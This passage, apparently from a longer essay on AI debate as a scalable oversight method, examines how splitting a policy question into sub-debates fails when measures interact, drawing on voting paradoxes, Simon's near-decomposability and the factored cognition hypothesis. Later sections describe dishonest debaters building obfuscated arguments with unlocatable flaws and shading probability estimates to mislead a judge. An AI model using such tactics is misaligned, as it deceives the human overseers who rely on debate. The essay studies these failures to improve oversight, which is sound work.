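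Their smaller examples are more informative. Three of the propositions were environmental bonds, which voters could approve or reject in only eight combinations. Voters in the county approved two and rejected one. Fewer than 6% of them had chosen that combination, which ranked fifth of the eight, while 26% had voted for all three bonds and 25% against all three. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, though only 18% of members voted for both.

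Scarsini (1998) proved in *A strong paradox of multiple elections* that the mismatch can be more extreme. Even the combinations closest to the winning one can receive no votes.

These results show that decisions on the parts can produce a whole that hardly anybody chose. They don't show that the whole is bad, because ballots don't record how people feel about packages they didn't vote for. In the three-voter example, each person gets what they wanted on two of the three propositions. If their preferences are separable and they care about each proposition equally, all three passing is everybody's second choice, or tied for it, and a reasonable compromise. The two bonds that passed in Los Angeles County may have been a similar compromise.

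The result is much worse when the issues interact. Suppose the three propositions are expensive building projects. Each voter wants a different two of them, and all three agree that building everything would be the worst outcome because it would bankrupt the town. If each voter votes for the two projects they want, every project still passes by two votes to one, and they get the package they all rank last.

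*A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that outcomes this bad are possible when some voters have nonseparable preferences. The winning package can lose a head-to-head vote against every other package, and every voter may rank it last. The paper also reports an example of one such paradox from an internet vote. It shows more about what can happen than about how often it does. Ballots alone could not establish the frequency, because they don't show how voters rank whole packages.

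Voters in this position don't know how the other issues will turn out, but their best vote on each issue depends on it. *Combinatorial Voting*, a theoretical study of elections on several issues at once, describes this as an exposure problem. Someone who wants the street closed only if a bus line replaces the cars has to guess whether the bus line will pass. The comparison with AI debate is our own. The judge in a sub-debate about the street has to make the same guess, with even less information if the judge can't see the other sub-debates.

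Brams and colleagues suggest that people could vote on whole packages, either by approving as many as they like or by ranking them. They concede that ranking more than about eight packages would be burdensome, and three yes-or-no issues already produce eight. Lacy and Niou also considered votes on sets of issues, but found that trading votes, or deciding the issues one after another, prevents the very worst outcomes. They think legislatures are better suited to both methods than referendums, which fits Fuller's preference for bargaining on polycentric problems.

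Voting on packages would not find the best plan for the invented town, either. Shopkeepers and commuters both like the package with all three measures best, so with one vote per group it would win over the residents' objections. That package has a total of 4 and leaves residents at −2, while the street closure and bus line together give every group 2. Choosing among whole packages accounts for the interactions between measures, but the town still has to decide how to weigh the groups against one another.

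### Why the real world may be easier

The million possible terms would matter less if most choices barely affected each other. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon thought this was true of many complex systems. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if its parts have strong links inside them and weak links between them.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after several hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. In the short run, one can therefore study each room almost independently of the others. In the long run the other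 rooms matter, but only through their overall temperature, so there is no need to measure each cubicle separately.

A table of heat flow rates between every pair of cubicles, with the cubicles listed room by room, has large numbers in square blocks along the diagonal and small numbers or zeros everywhere else. A table of interactions between policy choices could look the same, with transport measures in one block and school measures in another.

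Simon also showed that a problem becomes much easier when its parts give separate feedback. Opening a safe that has ten dials with a hundred settings each would take about fifty billion billion random attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, about five hundred attempts are enough. Recursive debate is meant to work in a similar way, with each sub-debate showing whether one part of the answer is right. In the invented town, the right choice about the street depends on the choice about buses, so a sub-debate about the street may be misleading if it assumes the wrong bus choice.

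Simon had a reason to expect such structure to be common. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever they put it down to answer the telephone. One builds stable units of ten parts and joins these into larger units. The other builds each watch as a single assembly and, if the chance of interruption is one in a hundred at each step, takes about four thousand times as long to finish one. Complex things that have had time to form are therefore likely to have stable parts.

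The argument works better for organisms and organisations than for policy questions. A town's departments may be nearly decomposable, as Simon thought most formal organisations were, but that only describes how officials divide their work. Transport and housing officials may seldom talk to each other even though a new housing estate fills the buses.

Simon wrote that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all imaginable systems, though far from rare in nature. He also suggested that people might fail to notice or understand important systems that lack this structure. And he made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy. This exception is a problem for policy because consumers also use the buses, pay the taxes and live beside the waste depot, so concerns about distribution can connect otherwise unrelated choices.

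### When clusters would help, and how to find them

Suppose a policy has twenty yes-or-no choices that fall into four clusters of five. Each cluster has 32 possible packages, so debaters could compare complete packages within each cluster and consider 128 in total, rather than 1,048,576 for the whole policy. An aggregator could then combine the best package from each cluster. This works only if the strong interactions fall inside the clusters and the clusters are small enough for a judge to compare whole packages.

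The combined effect of the weak links must also be small. Of the 190 pairs, 150 connect choices in different clusters. If each of these pairs adds or subtracts at most 0.1 points, and no interactions across clusters involve three or more choices, choosing cluster by cluster can lose up to 15 points. Many of the effects would probably cancel out. But the best package in the invented town beats the next best by only 2 points, so even small links can matter.

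Simon's parts are nearly independent only in the short run, but a street layout or a school building lasts for decades. In the long run, it would help if the clusters affected each other only through a few overall quantities, as the rooms do through their temperature. A shared budget may come close to this. The council could give each cluster a spending limit, but somebody would still have to set the limits by comparing what the clusters could do with the money.

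Analysts can look for clusters by building Simon's table directly. For twenty choices, this means valuing the package with no changes, the twenty single measures and the 190 pairs. Those 211 judgments give every pairwise interaction, and analysts can then rearrange the table to see whether it forms blocks. The town's −8 shows why they should also pick some larger packages, predict their values from the pairs, and compare the predictions with fresh judgments of each whole package.

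Describing packages by their consequences may require fewer checks. The values of noise, cost and travel time can be added up even when the measures that produce them interact strongly, because the predicted noise and travel time already include the causal interactions. Keeney describes a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman: if two overlapping groups of attributes are each preferentially independent of all the other attributes, then so are their union, their overlap and the part of each group outside the overlap. With twenty continuous attributes, checking 19 overlapping pairs instead of every group is therefore enough to establish mutual preferential independence. But someone must still predict the consequences of complete packages before adding up their value.

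All of these tests need people or models that can judge at least some packages as wholes, an ability that recursive debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Debate could reduce the need for this ability, because one good counterexample refutes a claim that two choices are separable. If Alice proposes to settle the street and the bus line in different sub-debates, Bob only has to show that closing the street is a mistake without the bus and an improvement with it. Showing that no such reversal exists among twenty choices is much harder, and Bob's failure to find one is strong evidence only if he is good at searching for them.

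## Four ways to split a policy question into sub-debates

Before two AI systems can debate the town's plan recursively, somebody has to decide what each sub-debate will be about. The debaters could discuss each affected group separately, or each measure separately. They could also go through the measures in sequence, with each judge knowing what earlier judges decided, or compare complete packages of measures.

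The table shows each method's result if every judge answers correctly and the town wants the highest total. Any shortfall from 6 then comes from how the debaters split the question, since nobody has argued badly or believed a false claim.

| Split | A typical question for the judge | Package chosen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By group | How much would residents gain from closing the street and starting the bus line? | C and B, if the aggregator adds up the gains | 6 |
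| By measure | Would the car park improve the town as it is today? | P | 2 |
| By measure, in sequence | The council has approved the car park. Should it also close the street? | P, or C and P, or all three | 2, 3 or 4 |
| By package | Is C and B better than C, B and P? | C and B | 6 |

### By group

Suppose Alice claims that closing the street and starting the bus line is worth 6 points. She splits this into a gain of 2 points for each of the three groups, and Bob picks which group's number to dispute. The interaction between the measures doesn't cause a problem, because every sub-debate covers both measures together. The judge of the sub-debate about residents considers a closed street with a bus running, which is what residents would get.

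Alice can compare two packages in the same way. Compared with adopting all three measures, her package leaves shopkeepers and commuters worse off by 1 point each and residents better off by 4. Her package is therefore better by 2 points overall, and Bob can challenge any of the three differences.

This works because the town's total is defined as the sum of the groups' gains. The judges also have to report amounts on a common scale. If each judge said only whether a group would gain, and the aggregator took a majority vote, a package of the bus line and car park without the street closure would pass. Shopkeepers and commuters would both gain from it, but residents would lose 5 points and the total would be −2.

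People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about the aggregator. Adding up the gains favours the street closure and bus line. So does choosing the package that is best for the worst-off group, since no other package gives every group at least 2 points. But two of the three groups prefer all three measures, so giving each group one vote would select those instead. A weighted sum also changes the result if residents count for less than half as much as each of the other groups.

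The judge in the residents' sub-debate finds out how much residents would lose from a car park, but none of the sub-debates can settle how much that loss should matter. The parties decide that when they agree on the aggregator, before the debate begins. So this split deals well with the interactions between measures, but it leaves the main dispute over values outside the debate.

### By measure

Splitting the plan by measure probably seems most natural, because council agendas usually list measures separately. Each judge compares one measure with the town as it is today, so the judges reject the street closure and the bus line, each of which would do harm on its own, and approve the car park.

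All three answers are correct, and Bob can't win by disputing any of them. Yet compared with the resulting package, the best one (the street closure and bus line) would make residents and commuters better off and give shopkeepers the same 2 points. More careful judges would not help, and anyone checking the record of each sub-debate would find nothing wrong.

The result depends on what the judges assume about the other measures. If each judge assumes that the other two will go ahead, closing the street raises the total from −2 to 4 and the bus line raises it from 3 to 4, so both pass. The car park lowers the total from 6 to 4, so it fails, and the town gets the best package from three separate yes-or-no questions.

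That is partly luck, because the assumption helps here since the street closure and the bus line depend on each other. It does harm when measures compete. If a town can afford a library or a swimming pool but not both, and each judge assumes that the town will build the other one, both judges reject the measure before them and the town gets neither. The judges would have to know which measures help each other before they could choose the right assumption.

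### By measure, in sequence

The judges could instead decide the measures one at a time. Each judge would know the earlier decisions and assume that the measures still undecided won't be adopted. There are six possible orders.

| Order | Measures approved | Total | Shopkeepers | Residents | Commuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, P | P | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| C, P, B | P | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B, C, P | P | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
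| B, P, C | C and P | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P, B, C | C and P | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P, C, B | C, B and P | 4 | 3 | −2 | 3 |

No order of decisions reaches 6. Without a car park, the street closure and the bus line each look harmful until the other is in place, so neither can be approved first. If the judges approve the car park first, they can then approve the closure, followed by the bus line, but the car park stays in the plan because nobody asks whether it is still needed.

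A group that sets the order can therefore change the outcome in its favour without winning any argument about the merits. Shopkeepers and commuters would both want the car park first, then the closure, then the bus line. Residents would want the closure last, because both orders that put it there end without a bus line and give them a gain of 1.

Revisiting earlier decisions, as in Polanyi's method, removes this power in the town's case. The street closure and bus line together are the only package that no single change would improve, so repeated rounds reach it from any starting point and in any order.

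Without the option of a car park, though, the council would still be stuck at 0, and a plan with twenty choices could get stuck in many places. Judges would have no sign that this had happened, because they would have good reasons to reject every proposed change.

Judges could also look ahead. The judge deciding on the street could compare the best plan that includes a closure, worth 6, with the best plan that doesn't, worth 2. Deciding the parts in any order would then lead to the best package. But the judge would have to work out the best way to complete the plan both with and without the closure, which is a larger question than whether to close the street.

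*Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, by Xia, Conitzer and Lang, models voters who look ahead in this way. The voters decide one issue at a time, are perfectly rational and know each other's preferences, but they can still end up with very bad packages. A later version (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) showed that changing the order of the issues cannot completely prevent this.

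If the town's three groups voted with this kind of foresight, shopkeepers and commuters could use their majority to outvote residents at every step and get all three measures in any order. Whoever sets the order would therefore lose their power over the result.

### When a sequence is safe

Deciding the parts in sequence is harmless for some questions. *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* (Lang and Xia, 2009) uses the example of a group choosing a shared menu. Someone may want red wine with meat and white wine otherwise. If that person's choice of main course doesn't depend on the wine, the group can choose the food first and then the wine, and nobody has to guess the result of one vote while casting the other.

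Their condition for a safe order, called O-legality (O stands for the order), is that every voter's preference on each issue may depend on issues already decided but not on later ones. Voters decide one issue at a time and learn each result before deciding the next.

This condition is much weaker than separability, under which the wine could not depend on the food at all. By our count, almost 9% of the possible rankings of the town's eight packages allow at least one safe order, and just under 1% are separable on each measure. Lang and Xia show that the gap can grow very quickly. With a yes-or-no choice followed by a choice among ten options, at least 180 times as many rankings satisfy their condition as are separable.

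For a group decision, everybody also needs to share the same safe order. Lang and Xia think this is reasonable in many real cases, such as electing a president, then a vice-president, then a treasurer. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) reports that in early work on the condition, researchers assumed the order was known beforehand. In a policy debate, somebody would have to find the order and persuade the others that it was safe.

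Sometimes no safe order exists. In another of Lang and Xia's examples, five voters decide whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two most want the pool alone, two most want the court alone, and all four rank building both last. The fifth wants both. If they vote on the two projects at the same time, and each votes for the projects in their favourite package, both pass, as all three expensive building projects did.

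Voting in sequence prevents this, but the order then determines what gets built. If the town votes on the pool first, the pool passes, and four voters then reject the court because there is already a pool. If the town votes on the court first, it gets a court and no pool. The four voters can't vote safely on whichever project comes first, because their preference on each depends on the other.

Longer sequences can produce worse outcomes. Lang and Xia construct a vote on three issues that selects a package even though four of the eight possible packages would be better for every voter.

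The town has no safe order for deciding the measures either, even if a single judge applies the total throughout. The right decisions on the street and the bus line depend on each other, and the right decision on the car park depends on both.

Lang and Xia also allow a group to decide several issues together as a cluster. If the judge first compares all four combinations of street and bus line, doing both is best. The judge then rejects the car park, and the town gets its 6 points. If the car park comes first, it passes, and the best the judge can then do is adopt all three measures, for a total of 4.

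Strictly, even deciding on the street and bus line first breaks the rule. Without a car park, leaving the street open is better than closing it with no bus line, and with a car park the reverse is true. This does no harm because the best combination of street and bus line is the same with or without the car park. So following the rule is sufficient to make a sequence safe, but not necessary.

Lang and Xia wrote about voters, and the application to sub-debates is ours. They show that any two safe orders lead to the same outcome, so developers could check for unsafe orders by running the sub-debates in two different orders. If the verdicts differ, at least one order was unsafe. Agreement would be weaker evidence that both were safe, because three of the town's six orders reach the same verdict, the car park alone.

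If there is a safe order and one judge's ranking governs every decision, deciding in that order finds the best package. Lang and Xia prove a more limited result for groups: a safe sequence of majority votes finds the package that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if such a package exists. In general, a safe order does not rule out an outcome that everyone would exchange for another.

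### By package

Debaters can avoid the problem of order by arguing about complete packages. Alice claims that closing the street and starting the bus line is the best package. To refute her, Bob only has to name one better package, but here he can't.

Irving and colleagues made the same point about their holiday example. If the judge can correctly rank any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, and the judge doesn't have to rank the full list. If Alice names anything less than the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins, so Alice can win only by naming the best.

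That is a large advantage over voting on packages, because the judge compares only the two that the debaters name.

Naming a package at the start also stops Alice from changing her story. When the debaters split the plan by measure, the claim about the street can rest on one assumed future and the claim about the bus line on another, and no single judge sees that they conflict. Irving and colleagues used a similar rule in their experiment with handwritten digits, where the dishonest program had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, and they reported a success rate of 88.9%. Without that rule, the dishonest program won if the judge chose any wrong digit, and the rate fell to 74.4%. The reason for committing in advance seems to be the same for packages, though they differ from digits in many ways.

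### Why debate can handle interactions in principle

Irving and colleagues proved a mathematical result that shows how far this idea can go. They replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means, roughly, that its running time grows like a fixed power of the length of the question, q, such as the square or cube. Checking every package takes far longer, because each new yes-or-no choice doubles the number of packages.

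Without help, H can answer only questions that are easy to work out directly, a class computer scientists call P. If an AI system may suggest an answer, H can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, a class called NP. "Is there a package worth at least 5 points?" is this kind of question, because the AI system can suggest the street closure and bus line, and H can check that together they are worth 6.

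Whether a package is the best is harder to check, because no single fact about it proves that every rival is worse. A debate handles this by letting Bob respond:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

The formula means that there is a package x that H accepts as at least as good as every rival y. Alice chooses x and Bob chooses y. If x is the best, no choice of y can beat it, so H can compare x with the one rival that a strong Bob picks instead of with every rival.

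Further replies allow more complicated questions. The town might choose a plan, the bus company might respond with a timetable, and the town might then set its parking charges. Alice now claims that there is a plan such that, whatever the company does, the town has a good response. This adds another "there is" to the formula:

∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z)

Debate can settle every problem in PSPACE if the number of replies can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include finding perfect play in many board games and adding up an enormous list of items that are each easy to check.

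The proof uses the known result that any PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" claims, with a simple test at the end. In the debate, Alice chooses at each "there is" and Bob chooses at each "for every". If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

This argument doesn't require the value of a package to be a sum of separate parts. H only needs to work out the value from a complete description, which can include as many interactions as H has time to process. So polycentricity rules out splitting a question by single choices, but not debate itself.

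In theory, debate can handle even the million interaction terms that a plan with twenty measures might have. Alice would state their sum, split the terms into two halves with a sum for each, and let Bob choose which half to dispute, as they did when counting primes. About twenty rounds would narrow the dispute to a single term. But that term might be the extra effect of twelve measures together, beyond the effects of every smaller combination. A program with the right table could look this up, but it is hard to see how a person would judge it.

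Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". They don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem also assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes on the final question. Those assumptions are the most likely to fail for policy.

### What comparing packages costs

To refute Alice's proposal, Bob has to find a better package. Three packages are better than the car park alone, two are better than the street closure and car park, and only one is better than all three measures together. The closer a wrong answer is to the best package, the harder it is to refute, though the town also loses less if Bob misses the refutation.

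With twenty measures, searching through all the rival plans could take a lot of work. Bob may also win without finding the best plan. When he refutes Alice's proposal of the car park alone by adding the street closure, the judge learns that she was wrong, but the town still has only a plan worth 3.

Comparing two transport plans is also much harder for the judge than checking whether 9 is prime, because the judge has to consider shops, noise, journeys and parking together. The debaters can make the task smaller by splitting the comparison by group. A leaf question might then be how much worse off residents would be if the town added a car park to a closed street with a bus line. This is still difficult, but it covers only one group and one difference between the plans, and it includes the measures that affect the answer.

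Some packages may be too different to compare. In Irving and colleagues' example of Alaska and Bali, Alice could argue that nobody can confidently rank the two, and Bob would then have to point to an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. They wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that position, but they saw that debate would be useless if this argument always won.

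This would probably come up more often in debates about policy than in debates about holidays, because so many policy comparisons weigh one group's loss against another's gain. A debate that ended with two packages too close to call could still be useful if it had ruled out most of the others.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Comparing packages by group works for the town if a person can answer the resulting leaf questions. The factored cognition hypothesis is the much broader claim that people can do any task by repeatedly splitting it until one person can handle each piece.

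The strong version of the hypothesis requires people to find the right split themselves, while the weak version requires only that a good split exists and that people can check it when shown it. Iterated amplification needs the strong version if people do the splitting, but debate needs only the weak version because the debaters search for the split.

Researchers have defined the debate version more precisely. Whenever Alice splits a claim into subclaims, one of the subclaims is that the others together imply the original claim, so Bob can dispute that too. Alice decides when to stop. She wins if the judge can confidently verify the last disputed claim, and loses if the judge is unsure.

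Let d measure how hard a claim is for the judge to verify, on a scale where 1 is the hardest claim the judge can manage. If T is a tree of claims that Alice could use and p is a path through it that Bob could choose, debate can settle the question when

min over T of (max over p in T of d(p)) ≤ 1

where d(p) is the difficulty of the claim at the end of the path. Alice chooses the tree whose hardest path is as easy as possible, Bob chooses that hardest path, and the judge must be able to cope with what is at the end of it.

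For the town, one such tree has 21 leaf questions, because Alice compares her package with each of its seven rivals and splits each comparison into the effects on three groups. The weak version holds for the town if a person can answer the hardest of these questions. The split by measure fails because Alice would have to include the claim that judging each of the three measures correctly on its own gives the best package. That claim is false, so Bob wins if the rules let him dispute it.

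The strong version requires much more of people. A school pupil can follow a proof that there are infinitely many primes once somebody suggests using any finite list of primes to find another prime, but few pupils would think of that themselves. Similarly, most people could see that the street closure works better with a bus line if a debater pointed it out. But a person dividing the plan among assistants might never consider whether the two interact, and might assign them to different assistants.

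Some researchers think a big enough search could make up for this. If every person in a tree asks two subquestions and the tree is a hundred levels deep, it contains about 10³⁰ people, who could try many bad splits before finding a good one. Others doubt it because people get better at splitting a problem as they come to understand it, so someone who doesn't understand it yet may search in the wrong place however many assistants they have.

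### Can people split problems at all?

A more fundamental objection is that people are generally bad at splitting problems, a familiar difficulty in companies. On this view, a business owner who knows what a contract is for and a lawyer who knows the law usually write a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law, even though both are honestly trying to help.

An engineer's account of product design illustrates the difficulty. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but they have to constantly explain things to each other. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip goes away once somebody realises that the customer needs something else. The engineer thinks the project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth as much time on it, because nobody would understand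 enough of it to notice such solutions.

These are polycentric problems in Fuller's sense, although the engineer doesn't use the term. The right laser depends on the algorithm, just as the right decision about the street depends on the bus line.

The objection is consistent with some problems splitting well, as production lines show. But a recursive method also has to split the subproblems, and then their subproblems. If one important piece can't be split and is too hard for a person to handle whole, it may spoil the final answer. The formula for debate has the same weakness, because Bob can choose any path and the judge must be able to handle the hardest one.

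Defenders of splitting point to the success of large organisations. One defender says that among technology start-ups backed by one well-known investor, a company's value when it is sold or listed rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Large companies must therefore benefit from the extra people, and much of that benefit seems to come from dividing up the work.

The sceptics have two good replies. A company may hire people because it is already valuable, and Instagram had only about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. More importantly, a hundred people can spend a hundred times as many hours on a problem as one person. Company valuations therefore don't show whether a group can succeed when each member does only a small part of the thinking, which is the question for factored cognition.

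Defenders also argue that copies of an AI model would cooperate better than office workers. The copies could share a goal, which would reduce office politics, and developers could work out a good procedure once and use it everywhere. Better cooperation might well help with badly run meetings, but it would not help in the town example, where the judges who split the plan by measure cooperated perfectly and still chose a package worth 2.

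Markets are a better example for the defenders, because they coordinate millions of interacting decisions. Somebody buying aluminium doesn't need to know how their purchase affects the makers of steel or plastic, since the price roughly reflects what other people would have to give up. Even people who share a goal can use prices this way. During the pandemic, one group of housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about what each of them could do. They then switched to charging one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, so each person could decide alone.

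The charge worked partly because small risks very nearly add up. One person's trip to a shop adds about the same risk for the others whether or not somebody else goes for a walk. The effects of the town's measures, however, depend on one another. The council could still make separate decisions come out right by adding 5 points to the street closure's score and 4 to the bus line's, and subtracting 3 from the car park's. Judges who looked at one measure at a time would then approve the first two with a score of 1 each and reject the car park at −1. But to choose those adjustments, the council would already have to know how the measures interact. Markets find prices through many small trades, but the town can't find the right adjustments in a similar way, because it can't keep closing its street to test them.

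Most of the sceptics' examples and many of the replies are anecdotes, and Ought's experiments are more direct evidence. But the anecdotes count more against the strong version of the hypothesis than against the weak one. A business owner who can't write a good contract might still be able to choose between two versions of a clause when opposing lawyers explain what each would do. An AI debater that understood the whole device could suggest changing the algorithm, and a judge might be able to check that this fixed the problem with the laser.

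But to check it, the judge would have to consider the laser and the algorithm together. The same goes for the street and the bus line. If several choices in a policy all depend on one another, some leaf question must describe all of them, and the judge has to understand them well enough to see why one combination is better.

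## How sensitive a verdict may be to its subclaims

A recursive debate can fail if Bob doesn't know which subclaim to dispute, even when the debaters have split the question well and a human judge can answer every leaf question correctly. When Alice miscounted the primes up to 16, Bob could see which half of each range contained the mistake. In harder debates, both sides may know that an argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it.

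### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano ran into the obfuscated arguments problem after changing the rules of their physics debates several times. Some dishonest debaters made claims that were each true but together gave a misleading impression, so the researchers let the honest side dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer. Others used vague words and decided later what they had meant, so the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the early part of the debate. None of these rules stopped a dishonest debater from making an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

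The debater starts with a false answer and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that this claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defend each of those two points in the same way.

In an invented example, Alice says that a new bus line will cover its costs. She and her opponent, Bob, both know from similar lines elsewhere that it won't. Alice supports her claim with two subclaims: at least 5,000 people a day will use the line, and that many riders will be enough to cover its costs. At least one of these must be false, but neither debater knows whether the line will fail because it has too few riders or because its fares are too low. Alice then splits whichever subclaim Bob disputes in the same way. Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic in which exactly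 one claim is false however often the debater splits. After ten levels there would be 1,024 claims, and Bob would have no more reason to suspect one than another.

In debate experiments, physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string produced obfuscated arguments. Honest arguments could look much the same. In one honest argument, about 30 claims covered less than half of the full argument, and the two sides' widest disagreement about a claim at the leaves was 100% confidence against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim. An obfuscated argument also passes most checks, because almost every step that a judge picks is correct.

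The same thing can happen with prime numbers. RSA-2048 is a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into the claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that a factor exists, but Bob can't reliably tell which claim is false, because that ability would let him find the factors himself.

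Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a debate. Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is far harder than testing for primes, so a failure to find one means very little. Barnes and Christiano saw no similar warning sign in the physics arguments. An expert might feel that an argument's approach is suspiciously messy, but that feeling is learned from many other problems and is hard to justify to a judge step by step.

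They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for somebody to find a flaw by searching at random, or robust enough to hold unless it has many flaws. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Most later work has tried to define "robust enough" more exactly or to avoid splitting questions into subclaims.

### Writing out the whole argument

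*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate that doesn't split the question. Alice writes out her full argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't hide a flaw from Bob because he can check every step himself.

One example is a language model that drafts laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Asking experts to read a whole contract for every training example would be far too expensive. With this protocol, they read the same small number of sentences however long the contract is. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the judge does very little work and the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem itself. The honest debater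 wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

It would suit the invented town well, because the 21 comparisons that support the best package would fit on one page. But with twenty measures, Alice would need more than three million comparisons unless she knew a shorter argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same project, explains why this limit is serious. An AI system may reach its answer through shortcuts learned in training that people can't judge. If its reasoning takes a thousand steps, and each step needs another thousand to justify it to a person, the full argument has a million steps. Recursion would reduce this to about two thousand, because Alice would write out her thousand steps and then justify only the one that Bob disputes. But Bob may not know which of the thousand is wrong, and then the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

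The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice knows the things she claims. In the example with factors, he could multiply two large primes that he chose himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the result. If she confidently says there are no factors in a range where Bob knows there is one, he has shown that she claims things she doesn't know. The test works only if Alice can't tell it from a real question, and the post gives examples of problems for which Bob can't practically make such a test. Policy may well be another, because he would need to invent a realistic town whose best plan he already knew.

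### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still split the claim into subclaims but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, does the splitting, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true. Alice then chooses the subclaim to debate next and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. Bob only has to make estimates that are reasonable given what he doesn't know, and it is up to Alice to point to a mistake in them. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* in June 2025, and a corrected version of the paper followed in July 2026.

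An example with invented numbers shows how the payments work. Alice correctly claims that a bus line will shorten journeys, and Bob gives this only a 40% chance. Alice says that his estimate is too low and splits the claim into two subclaims, that the buses will be frequent and that they will avoid the traffic. Both subclaims are true, and the claim holds only if both are. Bob must now give a probability for every combination of answers.

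Bob could correct himself and call both subclaims certain. But that makes the original claim certain too, which contradicts his 40% estimate, and he loses points to Alice for the inconsistency. Or he could stay consistent by giving a 40% chance that both are true, 30% that only the first is and 30% that only the second is. Each subclaim then has a 70% chance. Alice picks either one and says the estimate is too low. The judge finds the subclaim true, and Bob loses points because his estimate was 30 percentage points too low.

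The protocol also gives Alice an opening payment that depends on how far Bob agrees with her, and it makes later payments count for more. If each stage counts twice as much as the one before, Alice's average payments are:

| Bob's estimates | Opening | Inconsistency | Leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40%, then he corrects himself | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
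| 40%, and he stays consistent | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Whatever Alice wins, Bob loses, so he does best by telling the truth from the start.

Now suppose Alice's claim is false. She has split it into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says the claim has no chance of being true, each subclaim has a 90% chance, and exactly one of them is false. Alice has to pick one subclaim. If she says 90% is too low, nine times in ten she is right and gains 0.1, but one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the false subclaim.

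### Why Bob has to consider the subclaims together

Bob's 90% for each of the ten subclaims would not have been enough to determine the probability of the claim if it requires all ten to be true. That probability is 90% if the subclaims are either all true or all false, about 35% if they are independent, and zero if exactly one must be false. Barnes and Christiano had encountered the same problem in their debates. An honest debater might be sure that two claims could not both be true, but could not express this by giving each a 50% chance.

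Bob must therefore give a joint distribution, which is a probability for every combination of answers. With q subclaims there are 2^q combinations, or 1,024 for ten subclaims.

The computation Bob needs grows even faster, as 2^(3q). To prove that a good enough Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start him with equal probabilities for all combinations and then correct him repeatedly. Each correction removes a difference that Alice could have used to tell his estimates from the truth. The number of corrections can grow as 2^q, and each one involves all 2^q combinations. Writing out the full distribution adds another factor of 2^q. For two subclaims, 2^(3q) is 64. For seven it is about two million, and for ten about a billion. Alice therefore has to split each claim into only a few parts.

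Nobody can run this procedure, because every correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and doesn't need much more computing power than Alice, provided the number of subclaims is small, but training would still have to find him.

### What stability requires

Bob lost a lot by lying about the bus line because there were only two subclaims. If there were ten, all true and all needed, he could again give the claim a 40% chance but spread the doubt across them, with a 6% chance that any particular subclaim is the false one. Each would then have a 94% chance, and Alice could win only 0.06 at the leaf. Under the payments in the table, Bob would have saved 0.15 at the start, so he would gain by lying, and an honest Alice would earn less than she should.

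The stability condition rules out arguments like this one. Let M be the aggregator, z the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and z′ a list that may contain errors. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero and every joint distribution of z′,

Pr[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ · ε whenever Pr[z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ] ≤ ε for every subclaim i

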